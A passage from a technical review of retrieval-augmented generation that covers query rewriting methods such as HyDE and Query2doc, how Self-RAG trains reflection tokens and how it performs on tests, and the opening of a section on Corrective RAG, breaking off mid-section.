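A rewriter can also depart from the question altogether. In *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings. A language model first writes a passage that answers the question, inventing details if it has to. The system embeds this passage and searches for real passages that lie close to it. It can also write N such passages and average their embeddings with that of the question:

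$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{f(q)+f(\hat d_1)+\cdots+f(\hat d_N)}{N+1}$$

Here f is the embedding network, q is the question and each d̂<sub>k</sub> is a made-up passage. The made-up passages are used only to find real passages, which the generator uses to answer the question.

The idea is that a passage resembles other passages more closely than a question does. Gao and colleagues used Contriever, an embedding retriever trained to match similar texts without labelled pairs of questions and relevant passages. They expected the embedding to filter out most of the false details, because a single vector can't preserve everything in a paragraph. They didn't test this filtering separately from the search results.

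*Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) applies the same idea to keyword search as well. It repeats the question five times and adds the made-up passage at the end. Without the repetition, a hundred-word passage would outweigh a six-word question.

Studies of such methods usually score the ranking of results rather than the final answer. The most common score is nDCG@10, or normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results:

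$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{\text{IDCG}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

The relevance of the result at rank i is rel<sub>i</sub>, and the logarithm reduces the weight of results further down. IDCG is the sum for a perfect ranking, so the score runs from 0 to 1. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when second, 0.5 when third, 0.29 when tenth, and 0 when lower than that. A drop from first place to third halves the score for that question, but it may not affect a RAG system that passes all ten results to the generator.

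HyDE raised Contriever's nDCG@10 from 0.445 to 0.613 on a 2019 set of web searches from TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations, while BM25 scored 0.506. But a version of Contriever trained on labelled searches reached 0.621 without HyDE's made-up passages. Adding HyDE to that version helped when InstructGPT wrote the passages (0.674) and hurt slightly when Flan-T5, a much smaller model, wrote them (0.602). Gao and colleagues recommend HyDE mainly for new search systems, and expect a trained retriever to take over most queries as usage data builds up.

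Query2doc shows a similar pattern. On the same web searches, it raised BM25's score from 0.512 to 0.662, but that of E5, a strong trained retriever, only from 0.743 to 0.749. On SciFact, which tests searches for evidence about scientific claims, E5's score fell from 0.704 to 0.675. The results also depended heavily on which model wrote the passages. With BM25, a model with 1.3 billion parameters raised the web-search score to only 0.520, while GPT-4 raised it to 0.692.

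### How an invented detail steers the search

In an invented example, someone asks when the Harrow Street footbridge opened, and the model's training data doesn't mention the bridge. The model writes that the footbridge, designed by Edwin Marsh, opened in 1894. The collection holds a local history with the correct date, 1931, and a biography of an engineer called Edwin Marsh, who opened a viaduct in 1894. BM25's word weights are 7 for "Harrow", 6 for "footbridge", 2 for "open", 5 each for "Edwin" and "Marsh", and 6 for "1894". If every matching word occurs once in a passage of average length, and common words count for nothing, the scores are as follows.

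| Search text | Local history | Engineer's biography |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 15 | 2 |
| Made-up answer alone | 15 | 18 |
| Question five times, then made-up answer | 90 | 28 |

The invented name and date put the wrong passage on top. Repeating the question restores the right order, because "Harrow" and "footbridge" now count six times each. This is consistent with the results for Query2doc, where the made-up passage alone scored 0.487, compared with 0.512 for the question alone. Repetition can't help when the question has no useful words to repeat, as with "that bridge by the mill", where the invented details may be the only specific terms in the search.

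A false detail in a generated passage does not always hurt the search. When asked who sings the theme song of the television series *Monk*, GPT-3 wrote a passage that named the right song and singer but gave 2002 as the year the show began using the song, a year too early. Wang and colleagues note the error, but the wrong date was unlikely to affect a search for the singer.

In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters what the model changing the query already knows. They asked each model the questions closed-book and grouped them by whether it could answer. They compared three ways of changing the search: adding keywords, adding a made-up answer as Query2doc does, and rephrasing the question with a trained rewriter called GaQR. These are the changes in nDCG@10 for BM25 on MS MARCO, a large set of real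 web searches, with Llama 3 8B as the model.

| Method | Model knows the answer | Model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | +0.016 | −0.016 |
| Made-up answer | +0.040 | −0.011 |
| Rephrased question | +0.018 | 0.000 |

The made-up answer gave the largest gain when the model knew the subject and a loss when it didn't. Those losses came from "what" and "who" questions. Made-up answers to these tend to contain proper nouns, which retrievers weight heavily. Even when the model lacked the knowledge, the method still helped with "how" questions, whose answers contain fewer proper nouns. Rephrasing the question was safer, probably because it requires less knowledge of the subject, but it helps less when the model does know the answer.

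The pattern has exceptions. On Natural Questions, made-up answers raised BM25's score by 0.074 even where the model didn't know the answer, presumably because a wrong answer can still contain the right words. With Contriever on MS MARCO, all three methods, including rephrasing, lowered the score in both groups.

Ambiguous names cause a different problem, because a model tends to write about the best-known person or place with that name. Abe and colleagues found that expansion usually helped, or at least did no harm, when the question was about the most popular meaning, but was less effective for rarer ones. Gao and colleagues averaged the made-up passages on the assumption that a question has one meaning, and left ambiguous questions to later work.

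The published gains are also hard to judge because the "hypothetical" passages may often contain real knowledge recalled from training, as Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*. They ran HyDE and Query2doc on three fact-checking benchmarks, with seven models writing the passages, and had GPT-4o-mini check whether the reference evidence supported any sentence in each passage. The evidence supported at least one sentence for more than 40% of claims in most settings, and for 83.5% in one setting.

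Their results on FEVER with GPT-4o-mini as the writer are typical. The score is recall at 5, the share of the reference evidence that appears in the top five results.

| | Original claim | With made-up passage, all claims | Passage contained the evidence | Passage didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with Query2doc | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| Contriever with HyDE | 26.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |

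Yoon and colleagues conclude that the methods help consistently only when the model already holds the evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the scores for the original claims cover all claims, not just those in the last column. Claims outside the model's knowledge may also be hard to search for with any wording. Still, the results fit those of Abe and colleagues and suggest that searching with a made-up answer works best on questions the model could often answer without a search. Benchmarks built from Wikipedia will therefore tend to overstate the method's value for private or recent documents.

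Removing unsupported words should improve the ranking if they are the main problem. In *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026) found that HyDE added about 57 terms to the average query that no relevant document supported, and Query2doc added about 28. Their filter, SAFE-QE, reduced the number to about four by keeping only terms that appear in the results of a first search and that the model produces repeatedly.

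The cleaner queries didn't improve document ranking overall. Across four collections, nDCG@10 was 0.403 with the filter, 0.399 with HyDE, 0.411 with Query2doc, and about the same with the original query. Most unsupported terms seem to be harmless, at least on average. An unsupported term also isn't necessarily false, since a true statement can use words that no relevant document contains.

By contrast, SPLADE, a strong retriever that learns which words matter in a text, did best with the original query. Its average score over six collections was 0.596 with the original query, 0.535 with Query2doc and 0.559 with the filtered terms. Filtering recovered around 40% of the loss from Query2doc.

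### Splitting the question before the search

ChatGPT's rewrite of the Curzon question was a small example of question decomposition, in which a model splits a question into several searches. The system runs each search separately and then has to combine the results. In *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), each rewritten query retrieves its own passages, and the generator receives the four best from the combined list. This method is simple, but passages for one easy sub-question could fill all four places, leaving none for the others.

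Splitting a question into sub-questions works best when the parts don't depend on each other. To compare the populations of two towns, a system can look up both at once. To find the birthplace of a film's director, it needs the director's name first, so a rewriter can't write the second query in advance unless it already has the name. Methods that use earlier results to write the next sub-question avoid this limitation.

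Rewriting can also clarify ambiguous questions. Tree of Clarifications, for example, expands a vague question into more specific ones. In a comparison by Wang, Cao and colleagues, it reached an F1 of 0.658 on AmbigQA, a set of general questions that are often ambiguous, while the best system without a rewriter scored 0.649. On an exam about securities regulation, it answered 42.8% of questions correctly, compared with 50.3% for the best system without a rewriter. More specific questions don't help much if none of them uses the regulations' vocabulary.

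Some questions also need logic that a search doesn't perform. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (Killingback and Zamani, 2025) includes queries such as "German spy comedy films, or 2000s comedy-drama mystery films". A system could handle the "or" by running two searches and merging the lists. A request for 1990s films that aren't action films is harder, because a retriever will readily return the action films. The best of nine retrievers scored only 0.231 on such queries. Killingback and Zamani suggest, without testing it, that decomposition might help, but only if the system also has rules for weighing and combining the results.

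### Rewriting questions that already match

*Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026) gives the clearest warning about routine rewriting. Kotte tested a common industry practice, in which a language model is given a short instruction to make the question clearer and add context. The model sees no search results and gets no special training. Kotte used Ministral 8B as the rewriter and two embedding retrievers, MPNet and BGE, each in its original form and in a version tuned on financial questions.

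| Collection | Queries | Average change in nDCG@10 | Range over four retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (personal finance) | 648 | −9.0% | −10.9% to −6.1% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 300 | +0.3% | −1.1% to +2.1% |
| TREC-COVID (pandemic research) | 50 | +5.1% | −0.7% to +10.6% |

These are relative changes. On FiQA, for example, the original MPNet fell from 0.500 to 0.448. The FiQA loss is well supported, since all four retrievers got worse, the set is fairly large, and the loss persisted when GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting (−7.7%). The gain on TREC-COVID was measured on 50 queries and is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing three collections.

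Much of the harm came from changes to single words. One user asked whether it was possible to "transfer" stock into a Roth IRA, an American retirement account. The rewriter changed the verb to "rollover", but the relevant document used only "transfer", and the query's score fell from 1 to 0. Another user asked how "taking over payments" works, meaning in personal finance, and the rewriter added a reference to e-commerce platforms. Substituting words was useful on TREC-COVID, where changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19", the name most of the documents used, raised one query's score from 0.32 to 0.87.

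Kotte argues that the effect of such substitutions depends on whether the new words are closer to those in the documents. Replacement alone doesn't predict the outcome, since about 95% of the FiQA rewrites replaced at least one word, whether or not the ranking improved. The examples are convincing, but the statistical evidence is weak. On FiQA, the share of query words that appeared in relevant documents fell only from 56.4% to 55.0%. On TREC-COVID, the typical replacement was 2.5 times as common in the collection as the original word for queries that improved, 2.0 times for those that got worse, and 2.8 times for those that didn't change.

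One remedy is to rewrite only the questions that need it. Kotte calculated the most this could gain with the original MPNet by taking the better of the original and rewritten versions of every query. Compared with never rewriting, this would raise nDCG@10 by only about 0.03 on FiQA and SciFact, and by about 0.08 on TREC-COVID.

A realistic chooser would gain much less. Kotte trained a simple classifier to predict harmful rewrites, using some information from the answer key. It still did little better than guessing, and its choices weren't reliably better than never rewriting. A simpler policy, rewriting for TREC-COVID but not for the other two collections, had a higher average score. That policy was chosen with the results already known, but an operator could approximate it by testing a sample of real queries and then turning rewriting on or off for the whole collection.

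The rewriter's instructions also affect the search. When Kotte told the rewriter to keep technical terms, names and numbers unchanged, the share of FiQA queries that got worse results fell from 35.3% to 23.6%. When the prompt invited the rewriter to add detail freely, the share rose to 42.4%. All these results concern rankings, so they don't show how many final answers would have changed. They also don't cover vague or conversational questions, where Kotte expects rewriting to help most.

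### Strong and weak retrievers

Killingback and Zamani tested rewriting on harder queries. Their benchmark, CRUMB, has eight tasks with long or complicated queries, including patient histories to match with clinical trials and descriptions of half-remembered films. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, wrote an answer, a relevant document or a full reasoning trace, and the retriever searched with that text. These rewrites were closer to HyDE than to paraphrases. The table gives the average nDCG@10 for five of the nine retrievers.

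| Retriever | Original query | Answer | Document | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.128 | 0.172 | 0.195 | 0.180 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.182 | 0.230 | 0.237 | 0.235 |
| GTE Qwen2 1.5B | 0.266 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.244 |
| Promptriever | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.301 | 0.321 |
| GTE Qwen2 7B | 0.346 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.289 |

Rewriting improved the weakest retriever's score the most in relative terms, but all three rewriting methods lowered the strongest retriever's score. Using a better retriever improved scores more than any rewriting did, since BM25 with its best rewrites scored little more than half as much as the strongest retriever with the original queries.

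Killingback and Zamani suggest that a strong retriever already captures what a complex query means, so extra text mostly adds noise. However, their setup may exaggerate the loss from rewriting. Retrievers that accept instructions received one written for each task with the original queries, but the same general instruction for every task with the rewritten queries. In a separate test, replacing the task instructions with a generic one hurt GTE Qwen2 7B more than the other two retrievers tested, so some of its decline may come from the instructions rather than the rewriting.

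The effect also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For mathematical problems that call for a particular theorem, searching with a generated answer raised even GTE Qwen2 7B's score from 0.374 to 0.427, and BM25's from 0.021 to 0.315. For half-remembered films, it cut GTE Qwen2 7B's score from 0.253 to 0.114. This is probably because Gemma could identify a standard theorem but often guessed the wrong film, and a wrong title sends the search to the wrong page. A larger model would probably name more of the films correctly, as Killingback and Zamani acknowledge. Even a strong retriever can therefore benefit when the rewriter supplies correct information that the query leaves out.

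### Teaching the rewriter the documents' vocabulary

If rewriters fail because they haven't learned the documents' wording, one solution is to train them on those documents. Wang, Cao and colleagues did this with R&R ("Read the doc before Rewriting"). In one of their examples, a user asks about "my wife and I" and a company called SUMEC, while the relevant regulation refers to immediate family members and to state-controlled enterprises with mixed ownership. A general rewriter can tidy the question but is unlikely to produce those terms.

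R&R first continues the rewriter's ordinary next-word training on the collection. It then trains the model on sample rewrites from GPT-4o, which had both the question and the correct answer and so could work out which points a search would need to cover. The continued training takes little compute. A model with 7 billion parameters processes 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 44 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

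The main test used questions from a Chinese licensing exam for securities professionals. GPT-4o-mini wrote every final answer, so the differences come from the search.

| Method | Share correct on the securities exam |
|---|---|
| Four earlier rewriting methods | 38.1% to 44.4% |
| Best system without a rewriter | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini as rewriter, prompted with examples | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o as rewriter, prompted with examples | 61.7% |
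| R&R with a 7-billion-parameter model | 62.2% |

The four earlier methods, which included Query2doc and the reinforcement learning approach of Ma and colleagues, did worse than the best system that left the question unchanged. This supports the warnings about general-purpose rewriting in a specialised field. R&R outscored all four by a wide margin, but it also had advantages they lacked, including the documents themselves and sample rewrites based on practice questions for the same exam.

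The continued training didn't teach models to answer the questions. Without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini got 20.1% right before training on the documents and 19.8% after. A rewriter apparently needs much less knowledge than a generator, since it only has to recognise which terms belong to a topic. This makes the approach more promising for private collections than made-up answers from a model that hasn't been trained on the documents.

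The benefit shrinks as the questions and documents become more alike. On questions about course syllabuses, R&R reached an F1 of 0.517, against 0.508 for the best system without a rewriter. On a broader set of finance questions, their accuracy differed by one percentage point. On general questions from AmbigQA, R&R scored slightly lower, at 0.625 against 0.649. GPT-4o with a few examples in its prompt beat R&R on all three sets and nearly matched it on the exam. An operator who can send questions to a large model may therefore gain little from training a small one.

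Tuning the retriever is an alternative to rewriting the question. In Kotte's tests, one pass over about 5,000 financial training questions raised the two retrievers' FiQA scores by 1.4% and 4.3%. These gains are modest, but rewriting lowered both retrievers' scores on the same questions.

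## How does Self-RAG train a model to judge passages and its own answers?

Some searches fail even when the query is well worded, and a plain RAG pipeline passes the results to the generator anyway. In Self-RAG, Asai and colleagues trained the generator to check them. Their model predicts whether a search would help, grades each passage retrieved, and grades what it writes from that passage. It outputs these judgements as reflection tokens, which are special words added to its vocabulary. The surrounding program uses the tokens to choose between alternative sentences.

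### The four reflection tokens

| Token | What it judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether a search would help with the next sentence | Yes, no, or continue with the current passage |
| Relevance | Whether a passage contains useful information for the question | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Support | How much of the sentence the passage backs | Fully, partially, or not at all (which includes contradiction) |
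| Usefulness | Whether the response is a helpful answer | 1 to 5 |

The support token is the one aimed at hallucination, but it detects only unsupported claims. A sentence that copies a passage's mistake is still rated "fully supported". The usefulness token doesn't measure truth either, since it is defined by how helpful and informative an answer is, regardless of whether it is factual. Self-RAG can therefore reduce factual errors only to the extent that the retrieved passages are correct.

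### Writing an answer one sentence at a time

Self-RAG builds a long answer by repeating these steps for each sentence:

1. The model reads the question and the answer so far, and predicts the retrieval token.
2. If the token is "no", the model writes the next sentence from its own parameters and grades its usefulness.
3. If the token is "yes", the retriever searches with the question and the previous sentence, and returns several passages (five by default).
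4. The model takes each passage separately. It grades the passage's relevance, writes a candidate for the next sentence, and grades that sentence's support and usefulness.
5. The program scores the candidates and keeps the best two. It extends both in the next round, because the second-best sentence may lead to the better answer. This procedure is a form of beam search.

Self-RAG considers the passages one at a time, like the original system of Lewis and colleagues, but it picks the best one instead of averaging over them. Each sentence therefore has a known source, which the program can cite. However, a single sentence can't draw on two new passages. To answer a multi-hop question, the model has to state the first fact in one sentence and use it in a later one. None of the six tests in the Self-RAG paper was designed around multi-hop questions.

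Self-RAG typically searches only once for short questions, according to Asai and colleagues' code page. On multiple-choice questions and PubHealth's true-or-false claims, the program adds up the scores for each possible answer across the passages and picks the answer with the highest total.

The program also doesn't have to take the retrieval token at face value. It can compare the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no", and search whenever

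$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}>\delta$$

Asai and colleagues set the threshold δ to 0.2 for most tests. If "yes" has a probability of 0.15 and "no" has 0.45, "yes" has 25% of their combined probability, so the system searches even though "no" is three times as likely. For ASQA, which requires citations, they set δ to 0. The published scores therefore come from a system that strongly favours searching, and are weak evidence of how well the model identifies questions that need no search.

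Raising the threshold sharply cut the number of searches on both datasets tested. Accuracy dropped only a little on PubHealth but more on PopQA, as one would expect for questions about rare subjects.

### How the program scores a sentence

Write x for the question, d for a passage, y<sub>t</sub> for a candidate sentence and y<sub><t</sub> for the text before it. The candidate's score is

$$f(y_t,d)=p(y_t\mid x,d,y_{<t})+w_{\text{rel}}\,s_{\text{rel}}+w_{\text{sup}}\,s_{\text{sup}}+w_{\text{use}}\,s_{\text{use}}$$

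The first term is the probability the model assigns to the sentence itself. The other terms are the grades, with default weights of 1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness.

Each grade uses the probabilities of all the token's possible values, so "fully supported" counts for less when its probability is low. The relevance grade is the probability of "relevant" divided by the total for "relevant" and "irrelevant". The support grade is the probability of "fully" plus half the probability of "partially", after scaling the probabilities of the three options to sum to 1. The usefulness grade is the probability-weighted average of the ratings from 1 to 5, which count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

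Suppose again that someone asks when the Harrow Street footbridge opened. The local history gives 1931. The repair notice mentions work on the bridge in 1958 but no opening date, and the model has wrongly given 1958 as the year it opened.

| Candidate | Sentence probability | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: opened in 1931 (local history) | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.30 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.3 |
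| B: opened in 1958 (repair notice) | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.50 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.9 |

The model gives B's wording a higher probability and B's answer a higher usefulness grade, but A has higher grades for relevance and support. A's support grade of 0.8 could come from probabilities of 0.7 for "fully", 0.2 for "partially" and 0.1 for "not at all". Without the support term, B would outscore A by 1.6 to 1.5. Any support weight above 0.2 is enough here to select the right date.

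An operator can change the weights without retraining the model. On ASQA, a higher support weight improved citation precision but lowered MAUVE, which measures fluency by how closely generated text resembles human writing. Asai and colleagues explain that longer and more fluent answers often contain more claims that their citations don't fully support. A stricter option is to discard every candidate the model grades as unsupported.

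### Where the judgements come from

Training a model to produce these tokens requires many graded examples, and paying people to grade them would be expensive. The researchers instead had GPT-4 grade a sample, using separate instructions and worked examples for each token. In one example, the question is how old someone must be to run for the US House of Representatives. The passage gives the age for the Senate, so the right grade is "irrelevant" even though the subjects overlap.

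The researchers then trained a second model, the critic, to imitate GPT-4's grades. The critic was a copy of Llama 2 7B, which is much cheaper than GPT-4 to run over a large training set. They also checked 20 of GPT-4's grades for each token against their own judgement.

| Token | Grades collected from GPT-4 | Researchers agreed with GPT-4 | Critic agreed with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 12,594 | 95% | 93.8% |
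| Relevance | 19,317 | 95% | 80.2% |
| Support | 11,181 | 90% | 93.5% |
| Usefulness | 3,831 | 80% | 73.5% |

The critic's weak result on usefulness matters little, because it mostly confused ratings of 4 and 5. Its 80% accuracy on relevance is more concerning, since relevance has only two values and carries full weight in the score.

The critic next annotated 145,619 existing pairs of instructions and answers. About 63% were general requests, such as writing a poem, and the rest came from knowledge-heavy sets including Natural Questions, FEVER and ASQA. For each sentence of an answer, the critic predicted whether a search would help. If it would, the retriever fetched passages and the critic graded them. The program then inserted the retriever's highest-ranked passage that was relevant and at least partly supported the sentence. If no passage qualified, it inserted one at random with its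 poor grades attached, so the training data also contained failed searches.

In one example, the question is when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out. The original answer was just a date, October 23, 2016. The annotated version adds a "yes" for retrieval, a passage about the season and a "relevant" grade before the date, and a "fully supported" grade and a usefulness rating of 5 after it.

The final step is ordinary next-word training on the annotated text. The generator learns to predict the answers and the tokens together, but the training ignores its predictions for the passages because the retriever will supply those. The critic is not needed after this. Ma and colleagues trained their query rewriter by running searches and rewarding the results, whereas Self-RAG does all the judging in advance, so training takes less compute.

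The retrieval token is a poor guide to whether Llama 2 needs a search, because it reflects GPT-4's judgment of which requests call for outside facts, and GPT-4 had no information about what Llama 2 had learned. One of GPT-4's worked examples recommends a search for the capital of France because a document could still help.

The support token has a related weakness. The graded sentences in the training data came from existing answers, most of them good, but in use the model has to grade sentences it has just written, including its own mistakes.

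### What the original tests found

The most informative comparison is with a Llama 2 7B model that the researchers trained on the same instructions and answers, but without passages or reflection tokens. This model received retrieved passages only at test time.

| Test | Same training data, no reflection (7B) | Self-RAG 7B | Self-RAG 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, rare subjects | 48.7 | 54.9 | 55.8 |
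| TriviaQA | 57.3 | 66.4 | 69.3 |
| PubHealth | 64.3 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 78.2 | 81.2 | 80.2 |
| ASQA, correctness | 31.0 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 5.0 | 66.9 | 70.3 |
| ASQA, citation recall | 7.5 | 67.8 | 71.3 |

These were strong results for small open models in 2023. The 7B version outscored retrieval-augmented ChatGPT on PopQA, TriviaQA and PubHealth. Its lead on TriviaQA was under one point, though, and ChatGPT without retrieval scored higher than both on that benchmark.

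The middle baseline shows how much of the improvement came from the training data alone. On PubHealth, Llama 2 7B scored 30.0 with plain retrieval, 64.3 after training on the instructions and answers, and 72.4 with Self-RAG's additions, so about four fifths of the gain came without reflection. The training data included FEVER, which, like PubHealth, is a set of claims to verify, and this probably helped. On PopQA, the training data accounted for about ten of the 17 points gained.

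On biographies, Self-RAG scored only three FActScore points higher than Llama 2 7B with a plain search. The 7B version of Self-RAG beat the 13B version, which Asai and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's tendency to write shorter answers that stay close to the source. FActScore doesn't penalize omissions, so some of the three-point gain may come from short, cautious answers.

On ASQA, Alpaca with plain retrieval gave more correct answers than Self-RAG, scoring slightly higher at 7B (30.9) and winning by 34.8 to 31.7 at 13B. The paper's claim that Self-RAG was the best open model on every task therefore doesn't hold for this measure. Self-RAG's clear gain was in citation, where the 13B version beat ChatGPT on precision (70.3 to 65.1) but not on recall (71.3 to 76.6).

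Even the citation gain comes partly from Self-RAG's design. Self-RAG writes each sentence from a known passage, so the program can attach the reference automatically. The small baseline models had to follow a written instruction to add reference numbers in the right places, and rarely managed it. A baseline with 5% precision may have been citing badly rather than making things up.

Self-RAG received extra web results for short questions and biographies. The baselines probably had access to the same results, because the instructions on Asai and colleagues' code page use the same input files for them, and those files already contain the retrieved passages. But the instructions give Self-RAG ten passages per PopQA question and don't specify a number for the baselines. If the baselines received fewer, part of Self-RAG's lead on PopQA could come from the extra text.

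### Which parts matter

Asai and colleagues also removed parts of the system one by one, using versions trained on 50,000 examples to save time. They tested these versions on PopQA, PubHealth and a sample of 150 ASQA questions. They trained one version on the plain answers without passages, while another always had the top passage but no reflection tokens. They report that both did much worse than the full system.

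Other changes affected only how the trained model ran. Always using the single top passage caused a large drop on PopQA and ASQA, which suggests that choosing among several candidates is important to the method. Removing only the support grade from the score hurt results on ASQA, which is the most direct evidence that the support token carries useful information.

Self-RAG's scores also rose as its training set grew from 5,000 examples to 150,000, especially on PopQA and in ASQA's citation precision. The version without reflection did not improve comparably between 50,000 and 150,000. Learning to grade evidence seems to take more examples than learning the format of the answers.

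### A model marking its own work

The main objection to Self-RAG is that the same model writes the answer and grades it. If it misreads a passage while writing a sentence, it may repeat the mistake when grading that sentence and so give it a high score.

Checking an answer against a passage is arguably easier than producing the answer from memory. A model that can't name a book's author can still compare a sentence about the author with a retrieved passage. In the same tests, Chain-of-Verification, which prompts a model to question and revise its own draft without retrieved passages, scored 71.2 on biographies with a 65-billion-parameter model. Llama 2 7B with plain retrieval did better, scoring 78.0.

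Self-RAG's answers stay close to the retrieved passages. Asai and colleagues took the questions that each model answered correctly on PopQA and TriviaQA, and checked whether the answer appeared in the retrieved text. It was missing for 15% to 20% of the correct answers from ordinary models, but for only 2% of Self-RAG's. This makes Self-RAG's answers easier to trace, but it also means that when a search fails, the model rarely answers correctly from what it learned in training.

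There is little direct evidence that the tokens agree with people's judgements. Human annotators examined 50 outputs from PopQA and the biographies. They found the answers often plausible and supported, more so on PopQA, and the relevance and support tokens mostly matched their own judgement. The finding about plausibility and support excludes outputs that the model itself had marked as irrelevant or unsupported. The earlier check of GPT-4's grades was even smaller, and agreement on 18 of 20 support grades is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

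The paper's examples are more revealing than its totals. In one, the model was asked who wrote *The Lie* and retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris. It graded the passage as relevant, named Harris as the author, and graded its answer as fully supported. The annotators marked both grades as wrong. Confusing the two titles made the answer and both grades wrong, which is the shared error that the objection predicts.

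In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, the first sentence repeated the passage, and the model graded it "fully supported". The next two sentences said that Bodrov was born in Moscow and that he was president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers, neither of which was in the passage. The model had chosen to continue with the same passage, and the printed output has no support grade for either sentence. The annotators still counted the tokens as correct because the only grades the model gave were right. A model can therefore have a high rate of correct tokens and still make unsupported claims.

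Self-grading does catch some errors. The model wrote that the banker Rory Tapner had been chief executive of Coutts since 2010, and graded this as contradicting the passage, which said that Tapner stepped down in 2015. But the sentence stayed in the output, because under the default settings a bad grade only lowers the score. Removing the sentence would require the stricter rule. Without that rule, the grade would help only readers who could see it.

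### Self-RAG in later tests

Later papers often use Self-RAG as a baseline, but they don't all test the same system. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) runs every method with the same generator, document collection and length limits, and warns that its settings may differ from the published ones. This makes the comparison more even, but a generator without Self-RAG's training can only imitate the method through prompts, so a poor score in that case may be weak evidence about the original.

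The training data can also distort comparisons in Self-RAG's favor. *Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection* (2025) leaves Natural Questions out of its comparison because Self-RAG trained on that set. *RAGLAB* (2024), a toolkit for comparing RAG methods, addresses this by training two copies of Llama 3 8B on Self-RAG's data, one with the reflection tokens to run Self-RAG and one without them to run the rival methods.

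Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026), in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, gave the original 7B model a recent test on rare facts. Their task is to complete a fact from a name and a relation, such as where a given person studied. All the retrieval methods searched the same Wikipedia passages. On MALT, a set designed for rare facts, these were the exact-match scores:

| Method | Generator | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
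| Closed-book | Llama 2 7B chat | 13.6 |
| RECOMP, which condenses the passages first | Llama 2 7B chat | 37.1 |
| Self-RAG | Llama 2 7B with Self-RAG's training | 54.2 |
| RC-RAG, the new method | Llama 2 7B chat | 58.6 |

Self-RAG did well for a 2023 model, scoring 17 points higher than RECOMP. RC-RAG scored higher than Self-RAG without training any model. It searches with several phrasings of the relation, so a search for "educated at" also finds passages that say "alma mater", and then summarizes the passages. But GPT-4o-mini writes both the phrasings and the summaries, so a newer model does much of the work of interpreting the passages before Llama 2 receives any text.

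The gap widened on facts that Wikipedia seldom mentions. For the rarest facts in a second dataset, WikiData5M, the best version of RC-RAG beat both Self-RAG and RECOMP by more than 13 points. This is probably partly because reflection can reject a bad passage but can't produce a good one that the search missed. The best version of RC-RAG also used a different generator, so its method may not account for the whole gap.

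Self-RAG can also help newer models. *SKILL-RAG* (2025) applied the method to Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model. Self-RAG raised Llama 2's four question-answering scores by 6 to 10 points over closed-book answering, and Qwen3's by 5 to 9. These gains combine the effects of retrieval and reflection, so they don't show how much reflection adds to retrieval alone.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RankCoT*, tested the relevance grade separately from the rest of the method. They prompted Llama 3 8B to judge whether each of five passages was relevant, yes or no, and discarded the rejected ones. Averaged over six question sets, the score rose only from 42.2 to 42.8. Training the model to make this judgement helped more. On the three sets used for this comparison, the average was 52.7 with no filter and 54.1 with a trained one. Both gains are small compared with the differences in the original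 Self-RAG paper, perhaps because a newer generator is less affected by an irrelevant passage in its prompt. Filtering passages is also only part of Self-RAG, which grades the sentences in its answers as well.

Prompting has nonetheless become the usual way to build this kind of checking. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes current software in which a model calls the search as a tool, rewrites its queries, and checks its answer against the retrieved text, usually without special training. This avoids annotating 150,000 examples and works with closed models, but the model still judges its own answers. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, lists compounding hallucinations among the main risks. When a model accepts a false statement at one step, the statement enters its working memory, and later searches and conclusions can build on it.

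## What can a system do when the retrieved passages are irrelevant?

Self-RAG can rank a bad passage below a good one, but it cannot replace the passages when all of them are bad. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) adds a small separate model between the retriever and the generator to score the passages. The system then trims them, replaces them with text from the web, or does both. The generator needs no new training, so the method also works with closed models. The method's short name, CRAG, is also the name of an unrelated benchmark.

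### Three possible actions

The scoring model, or retrieval evaluator, is T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model that Ma and colleagues also trained to rewrite queries. It reads the question with each retrieved passage separately, usually about ten in all, and scores the passage's relevance from −1 to 1. Yan and colleagues trained it on the nearly 13,000 PopQA questions outside the test set, with a target of 1 for relevant passages and −1 for irrelevant ones. Unlike Self-RAG's critic, which is about nine times as large, the evaluator doesn't need GPT-4's grades for training.

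Two thresholds turn the scores into an action:

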